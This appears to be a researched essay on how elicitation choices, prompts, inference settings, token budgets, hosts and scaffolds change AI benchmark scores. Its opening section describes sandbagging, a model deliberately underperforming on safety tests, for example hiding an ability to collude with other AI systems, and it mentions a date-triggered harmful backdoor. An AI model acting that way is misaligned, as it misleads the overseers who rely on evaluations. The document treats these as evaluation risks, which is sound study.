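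A test can also miss dangerous behaviour that no outsider is trying to produce. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this problem from deliberate misuse. In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for people who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to do harm. In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers try to find an upper limit on how dangerously the model might behave in real use, on inputs that were not in the test.

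A developer argues that a human-bounding test is good enough by comparing the testers' labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. The team only has to do at least as well as the adversary would. Its score is then an upper bound on what that adversary could achieve, although it is only a lower bound on the true maximum, A(m, B). The argument fails if the adversary is the whole machine-learning research community, as it may be once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. Redwood therefore suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, which works only while the developer still controls the model.

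Generalization-bounding elicitation is concerned with the model's own behaviour, so comparing labour does not help. The model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. A developer might try to remove sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on five dangerous tasks and then testing it on five others. If the model holds back on only one of the test tasks, such as colluding with other AI systems, the fine-tuning may have no effect on that behaviour. The low score would then be poor evidence of what the model could do after release.

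### Is attainable capability too open-ended to measure?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises a serious objection to the idea of an attainable maximum. There will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so nothing marks the point at which elicitation is complete. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and to over 30% with a million. Some evaluators report the score at which performance levels off as retries increase, but METR notes that this score is undefined if performance never levels off.

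Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because it can teach a model things it could not do before. Redwood remarks that even GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to separate the capabilities a model already has from those it shows only because of a highly optimised elicitation procedure. With unlimited training, many models could learn to pass a given test, so the maximum would provide very little information about the model before that training.

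Setting the limits B resolves much of this. AlphaCode's accuracy with a thousand retries is a definite quantity even if its accuracy with unlimited retries is not. There are also finitely many prompts, programs and training files of limited length, so one of them must give the highest score. The limits also make it less important whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If B allows a thousand training examples, the attainable maximum is the most that someone with those examples could get from the model, regardless of where the ability came from.

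For this to work, evaluators have to state B in full. Carro and colleagues list several of the items needed, including the type of access, the settings, the tools and the token budget. Staff time is harder to specify, since an expert in scaffolds may achieve far more in eighty hours than a newcomer would. According to the trade journal Pathology in Practice, an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured is in many circumstances the largest contributor to a medical laboratory's uncertainty. Two AI evaluators who agree on a token limit but not on the skill they assume could have the same problem.

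The attainable maximum is a definite quantity, but evaluators cannot try every prompt and program to find it. The best score they reach is a lower bound, and they have no direct way to tell how far below the maximum it lies. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes reporting the gap between an inner bound, which better elicitation extends, and an outer bound. For a real set of software repairs, the only outer bound that is easy to state is 100%.

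Evaluators can at least avoid relying on a single budget B by reporting scores at several budgets, as AISI now does, or by reporting the cost of reaching a chosen score, which is one of METR's alternatives. Sometimes the budget matters little. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Where scores keep rising, someone has to decide how much effort is realistic. Google DeepMind treats that as an open question, and further testing alone cannot answer it, because it depends on who might misuse the model and what they could afford.

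## How prompts, settings and computing budgets change results

After choosing what to measure, an evaluator must decide how to prompt the model, how long to let it work and how to score its output. Competent evaluators may reasonably differ on some of these decisions, such as how many tokens to allow. Other differences come from mistakes, such as a scoring program missing a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format.

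### Prompt wording and worked examples

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library uses a different prompt, two of the four tell the model to think step by step, and the default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80%. That six-point difference is about twelve questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, so the prompts may have made no difference.

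Wording matters much more when it determines whether the scoring program can read the answer. *Augur* (2026) describes a system in which a model must choose one of five permitted verdicts on a planned product change. With the system's own prompt, three models got between six and eight of eleven test cases right. With a generic prompt, they returned verdicts not on the list, such as "rollback", and one model fell from 73% to 0%. Eleven cases are too few to measure accuracy well, but chance does not explain a fall to zero. The model's judgement may have been no worse with the generic prompt, and an evaluator could have found the problem by counting the verdicts that were not on the list.

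The same prompt change can affect models differently. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the software company EPAM Systems, tested how accurately three models sorted 40 messages by what the sender wanted. The researchers ran the test five times with the original category descriptions and five times with a rewritten version. The rewrite raised the weakest model's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, lowered the middle model's by 3.4 and left the strongest model's unchanged. The middle model led the weakest by 94.3% to 89.7% with the original wording but trailed it by about three points with the new wording. Under the researchers' rule for separating effects from noise, only the 4.6-point gain counts as an effect.

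*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are still sensitive to prompts, in much the same way as smaller ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task. They found that rewording affected some models much less than others, and that the newest models had improved modestly. Evaluators can also run each task with several paraphrases and report the spread in results.

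Many prompts include worked examples. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), models sorted patients' questions by the kind of care they needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. But one model did worse with four examples than with none, and another did best with four.

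Longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on a mathematics test for models not yet trained to follow instructions, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model. On harder problems, examples could keep the model's own reasoning too short, so the developers left them out. Two other companies' models did substantially worse without examples.

### Why identical runs differ

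Repeated runs differ by design at temperatures above zero. They can also differ at temperature zero, even though the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* begins its explanation with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

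A server handles requests from many users in batches, and it may split up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The evaluator's request can therefore get slightly different rounding when the server is busy than when it is quiet. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) confirms that this can change the output when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

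In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on twelve hardware set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics competition, or nearly three problems, but only about 1 point on a test of 500 problems. Storing and processing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 eliminated the variation on the competition problems.

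Engineers can also make a server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got 1,000 identical answers, but its version slowed the server by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

Setting a model's temperature to zero to make its answers more repeatable can lower its score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one model solved 31.4% of software repairs at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero for reproducibility would have understated the model's capability by 11 percentage points.

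### How large the run-to-run spread is

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, on 500 repair tasks. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points. The spread did not shrink at temperature zero.

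Variation between repeated runs is the AI counterpart of a laboratory's repeatability. Chemists multiply the standard deviation by 2.8 to estimate how far apart two single runs will usually be by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that limit is about 4 points, so a 3-point improvement based on one run of each version may be due to chance. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation of the result to about 0.5 points, but it does not show how much a second evaluator's result would differ with another prompt or server.

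A model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

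Small test sets can produce much larger swings. When Grynets and colleagues repeated one comparison under nominally identical conditions, the estimated effect of a change went from +23.3 points to −9.3. They now repeat the runs on each side of a comparison and report a difference only if it exceeds the sum of the two sides' ranges. Under this rule they discarded an apparent gain of 18.7 points, because the ranges added up to 20.3, and kept a gain of 17.4 points on another measure, where they added up to 12.3. In their simulation with five runs per side, a true difference had to be nearly six times the run-to-run standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing, so the rule will miss many real but modest effects.

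### Reasoning effort and output limits

Many models let the tester set how much reasoning they do before answering. Higher effort often helps on hard problems but costs more, so testers can reasonably choose different levels. However, the setting doesn't always reach the model. Epoch AI found that when it accessed gpt-oss on Amazon's servers through an intermediary service, the setting wasn't passed on, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who sees no difference between effort levels should check for this fault before concluding that effort doesn't matter.

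A limit on output length can turn a correct line of reasoning into a wrong answer. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond. Some companies that serve the model allow fewer, and some services cut answers off below their advertised limit. Evaluators can look for answers that stop mid-sentence or that all end at the same length.

Models can also give short answers when they are well within their token limit. Grynets and colleagues had a model convert 1,802 files of database code from one system to another. For one file, whose correct conversion was about 60 kilobytes long, it returned 269 bytes and a remark that a complete conversion would need thorough rewriting. The longest answer in the run used 7,548 of the 32,768 tokens allowed, so the limit did not cause the short answer.

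### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators often let a model try each task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task, five independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one will succeed about 67% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 20% and 67% for the same model on the same task, if one scores single attempts and the other counts any success in five.

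The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is still 20%, but its pass@5 is only 46%, because retries don't help with tasks it can never solve. Bjarnason and colleagues' data show the same pattern. One model solved 34.4% of repairs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every repair had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts.

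Pass@k suits cases where someone can tell which attempt worked, as an intruder can when one of five ways into a computer system succeeds. The single-attempt score is more relevant for a shop's chatbot.

### Token budgets

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI security company Irregular reported results from computer intrusion tests in which models had far larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling added 3 points, for example, going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens would add about 13.

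Newer models gained more than older ones. A single attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several repeats. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

In later tests by the institute, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens also improved performance, by up to 59%, on two simulated networks that models had to attack in many steps. The gains had not levelled off. AISI also estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the most advanced models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours.

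*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside computer security by running six models on five other benchmarks. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
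|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems. The software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens.

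The models also had help besides extra tokens. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the score counted the best one. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Few users have an answer key, so the lower figure is the better guide to what they could get from more tokens alone.

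An evaluator can tell that a budget is too small if the score is still rising at the limit or if many attempts ran out of tokens.

### The company that serves the model

Copies of the same downloadable model can perform differently depending on which company hosts them. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that ran the same version of gpt-oss. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, although chance can explain some of the larger gap because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

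Epoch AI tested several downloadable models through different companies and found that each model's results varied by company. Some services rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI counted remaining errors as failures, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so the gaps are larger than a careful evaluator would report. The services handled a recently released model noticeably worse than an established one, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want to test new models first.

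The most direct check is to run a benchmark for which the developer has published a score and exact settings. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developer of the Kimi models, offers a set of such tests. The company investigated complaints about low scores and traced many of them to users who had set the wrong temperature or top-p, so its own service now enforces the right values. It also found widespread differences between its service and those of other companies. One of the tests requires long answers because they expose faults that short ones don't. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

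### Reading and scoring the answer

Even a multiple-choice test needs code to find the model's choice in its reply. If the code looks for "Answer: C" and the model writes "C is correct", the model gets no credit. When a second model judges open-ended answers, it adds its own noise. In one of Grynets and colleagues' tests, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it marked the same work again at temperature zero.

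Scoring code can also count a technical fault as a model failure. In the same project, one network outage caused 109 tasks to be recorded as failures before the researchers changed the code to record such cases as inconclusive. Another of their measures scored the model too highly. It compared the printed output of the original and converted programs and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. Because 11 of the first 20 original programs printed nothing, an empty conversion scored better than the real one.

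Evaluators can catch such faults by testing the scoring code on answers they know to be right, answers they know to be wrong, and a blank. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises them to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

### Telling mistakes from choices

If a mistake changes the test from the one intended, the evaluator should correct it and rerun the affected items. A deliberate choice changes what the score measures, so the evaluator should report it. The same setting can be either a mistake or a choice. A limit of 32,000 tokens is a choice if the evaluator sets and states it, and the result is a sound fixed-protocol score. If a server imposes the limit without the evaluator's knowledge, the published score comes from a different test than the one described. *Augur* used its generic prompt only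 to test whether the models would keep to a required format. The prompt was a fair test of that but a bad test of their judgement.

Repeating a test does not remove a mistake, just as repeating an assay does not remove a laboratory's bias. Grynets and colleagues therefore investigate a surprising score in a fixed order. They check first for outages, then for faults in the test software, and then whether an empty answer can score well on the measure and whether the difference exceeds the noise. They look for a cause in the model or the application built around it only after these checks.

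## How scaffolds change results

Changing the scaffold can raise a middling score to a nearly perfect one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The scaffolds differed mainly in how much of its earlier thinking the model could use at each move.

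### What a scaffold does at each step

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a coding agent takes fifty steps, the scaffold calls the model fifty times, and at the fiftieth call the model's only record of the earlier steps is what the scaffold includes in its input.

Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong date. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the bug report, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to open a file. The scaffold has to recognise the request, open the file, add the contents to the history and call the model again. It handles requests to edit the file or run the tests in the same way. If a reply is garbled or a tool fails, the scaffold may try again. When the history gets too long, it may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. It also needs a rule for when to stop.

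*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these steps is a design decision that can affect the score. For example, if the scaffold drops the messages about a failed repair, the model may try the same repair again.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe calls the model several times before each action. One call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

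### Why memory mattered on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI found the memory problem while investigating an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, and the model could no longer see its early moves.

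OpenAI kept the model's reasoning in the history and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It published scores only for the two changes together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

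OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses compaction and preserves the model's reasoning between calls in a form ARC Prize cannot read.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
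|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard scaffold at maximum effort, and the adapter run was cheaper at every effort level. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize runs each test once and does not average, so the differences of a point or two in the last column may be chance. Nobody knows whether low effort would again do worse than none on the Standard scaffold. The gap between the columns is at least 36 points in every row, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

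ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold as the same minimal interface for every company's models. The scaffold supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards this reasoning creates conditions that users of those products do not encounter.

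The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects scaffolds that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unequal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

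Both positions are reasonable, because the two scores measure different things. The Standard score is sound for comparing models under a fixed protocol, but a model trained to use its earlier reasoning will see its score drop more than others when the scaffold removes that reasoning. The adapter result is a better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do on these games, because it sets a much higher lower bound on that capability.

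ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but news coverage can omit the labels. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes widespread coverage, including that of its publisher, The Next Web, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold. On the Standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

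The gap persists in newer models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the Standard scaffold, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% on the Standard scaffold. Astra's lead shrank from about 20 points on the Standard scaffold to 2.5 points with adapters, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%.

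### What public software-repair scores show

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. Many teams have submitted results, each with its own combination of model and scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 134 submissions with published results for every task. Only 61 had a single usable label for the model, so the researchers reconstructed many of the details by hand.

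Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 34% and 63% of the tasks. By comparison, the thirty highest-scoring submissions were all within 8.8 points of one another.

Some of that spread would occur even if nobody changed the scaffold. Five combinations of model and scaffold appeared more than once, and their repeat submissions had a median range of 5.4 points. The range across scaffolds was about 2.9 times as large. The comparable ratio for food laboratories is about 2, although chemists calculate it from standard deviations. The 2.9 figure is rough because it rests on only five repeated combinations and ranges tend to grow with the number of results. The repeat submissions were also not exact repeats. Three submissions under one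 scaffold's name, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 40%, 55% and 63%, probably in part because the developers had improved the scaffold between submissions.

The audit also can't show that the scaffolds caused the differences. The teams chose which model to use and how much effort to spend, and a skilled team may have built a better scaffold and also tuned it more carefully to its model.

### When the better scaffold depends on the model

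If a scaffold raised every model's score by ten points, an evaluator could subtract ten and compare the models fairly. Liu and colleagues tested whether such a correction would work. For two scaffolds and two models, they calculated how much higher each model scored with one scaffold than with the other, then subtracted one model's gain from the other's. The result, called the interaction, is zero if switching scaffolds changes both models' scores by the same amount.

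The scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with the later Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between these gaps, 44 tasks or almost 9 percentage points, is the interaction between scaffold and model. Six of the nine interactions that the researchers could calculate remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In two of the nine cases, the order of the scaffolds reversed when the model changed. The scaffolds epam-ai-run and Agentless ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the opposite order with GPT-4o, with an interaction of about 15 points. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one of the models without knowing it. A fixed correction can't remove this bias, because the size and even the direction of the scaffold's effect depend on the model.

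### Why more tasks may not fix a ranking

Evaluators often respond to an uncertain ranking by adding tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much this helps. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks, which involved 54 models and 13 scaffolds and counted each reasoning setting as a separate model. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates the causes of variation in scores. With the symbols slightly simplified, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking is:

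R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS/n_s + V_rest/(n_t × n_s))

- V_M is the variance of the models' underlying ability, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. It is the difference that the ranking should capture.
- V_MT is the variance that arises because some models are relatively better at some tasks.
- V_MS is the variance that arises because some models are relatively better with some scaffolds.
- V_rest is what remains, including chance.
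- n_t is the number of tasks and n_s the number of scaffolds.

R lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the ranking would change less with new tasks and scaffolds. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not affect R, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose, using invented values, that V_M is 1, V_MT is 1, V_MS is 0.8 and V_rest is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.03, or 1.45, and R is 0.69. With 5,000 tasks, R rises only to 0.71, because the scaffold term stays at 0.40. With 25 tasks and four scaffolds, which takes the same number of runs as the original design, R rises to 0.79.

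On the real benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, based on the same data, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Such a leaderboard is therefore more trustworthy for a company choosing between two finished products than for a researcher who wants to know which underlying model is better.

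Hardy and colleagues also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks:

R_between = (V_M + V_MT/n_t) / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS + V_rest/n_t)

Here V_MT counts towards agreement because both scaffolds use the same tasks. With the invented values and 50 tasks, the result is 0.54. The estimates for the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research.

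Those estimates are imprecise because every benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On a benchmark of programming-competition problems, 13 models ran in only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so at most one model ran with both scaffolds. The data can show that scaffold coverage is too narrow, but for many benchmarks they are too sparse to estimate the harm accurately.

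An evaluator who wants to rank models across many kinds of work can also spread the tasks over several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Two comparisons that found little difference

Sceptics of METR's results have suggested that its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, underestimate models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR tested this by measuring models' time horizons with different scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using OpenAI's GPT-5.

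METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR also looked for faults that could have hidden an advantage. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary result for Claude Code. Another possible reason for the lack of improvement, based on the run records, is that people normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

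These results are good evidence against a large, general advantage for the companies' scaffolds, but they don't rule out a modest one. METR thinks small changes to how it ran these scaffolds might moderately improve results, and that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might also do better. It also sees preliminary signs that the better scaffold depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

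On other tasks, Claude Code may help the same model considerably. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. These results don't contradict METR's, because METR used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, running three downloadable models with three scaffolds on all 642 tasks in a revised version of that benchmark. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

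| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in results to the scaffold, 0.4% to the interaction between model and scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The remaining 65% is variation between runs.

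The scaffold's 0.3% is a share of the variation in individual passes and failures, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance, so it can be tiny even when average scores differ by several points. Averaged over the three models, the scaffolds' success rates range from 92.2 to 95.2%. The choice of model mattered clearly more, with rates from 88.5 to 97.1% when averaged over the three scaffolds, yet its share of the variation is also tiny.

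Two of the models also scored so close to 100% that no scaffold could have helped them much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold. Scaffold choice had a larger effect on token use for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

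GAIA tests general AI assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models from three companies on 139 of these questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. He published his hypotheses before collecting data, so he could not choose them to fit the results.

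The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, the model served as a planner that divided the task, an actor that carried out the parts and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 points, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. That gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The gap is also close to 14 points on the questions for which every combination had at least one attempt without a technical error, so 28 points is better treated as the high end of a range than as the size of the effect.

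The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had the same search tool and text editor, so part of ReAct's deficit may come from its tools instead of its simple loop. Only the comparison between the second and third scaffolds isolates the effect of the loop's structure.

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty attempts left out, this held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, which shows no decline. The three-role scaffold clearly beat ReAct for all three Anthropic models on the harder questions, but its advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance.

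### When the scaffold matters

Whether a scaffold has a large or small effect may depend on whether it gives the model something the task needs that other scaffolds don't. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differed in their access to what the player had already worked out, which the games require. The scaffolds compared by METR and by Dan and colleagues all gave the model suitable tools and let it build on earlier steps. Once a scaffold provides what the task needs, refining it further may improve results little. Removing features can even help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

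Scaffolds matter more on long tasks, where they must keep track of history and recover from tool failures. A multiple-choice question that takes one call requires neither. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often affects results more than the model does, but they limit the claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability. Similar ability matters because a ten-point scaffold effect could easily reverse the order of two models that solve 62% and 58% of the tasks, but not of two that solve 80% and 20%.

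The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the weakest of the three models was the most sensitive to the scaffold. But GPT-6.2 Astra still gained about 30 points from an adapter on ARC-AGI-3, and on GAIA's harder questions Anthropic's largest model gained at least as much as its smallest.

A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result without any decision by the model, and the scoring checked only the format of the records, not their contents. A Kimi model and a Claude model both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8.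 When the researchers left those steps to the models and checked the records against the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 97%. Changing only the scaffold or only the scoring was not enough to reveal these differences.

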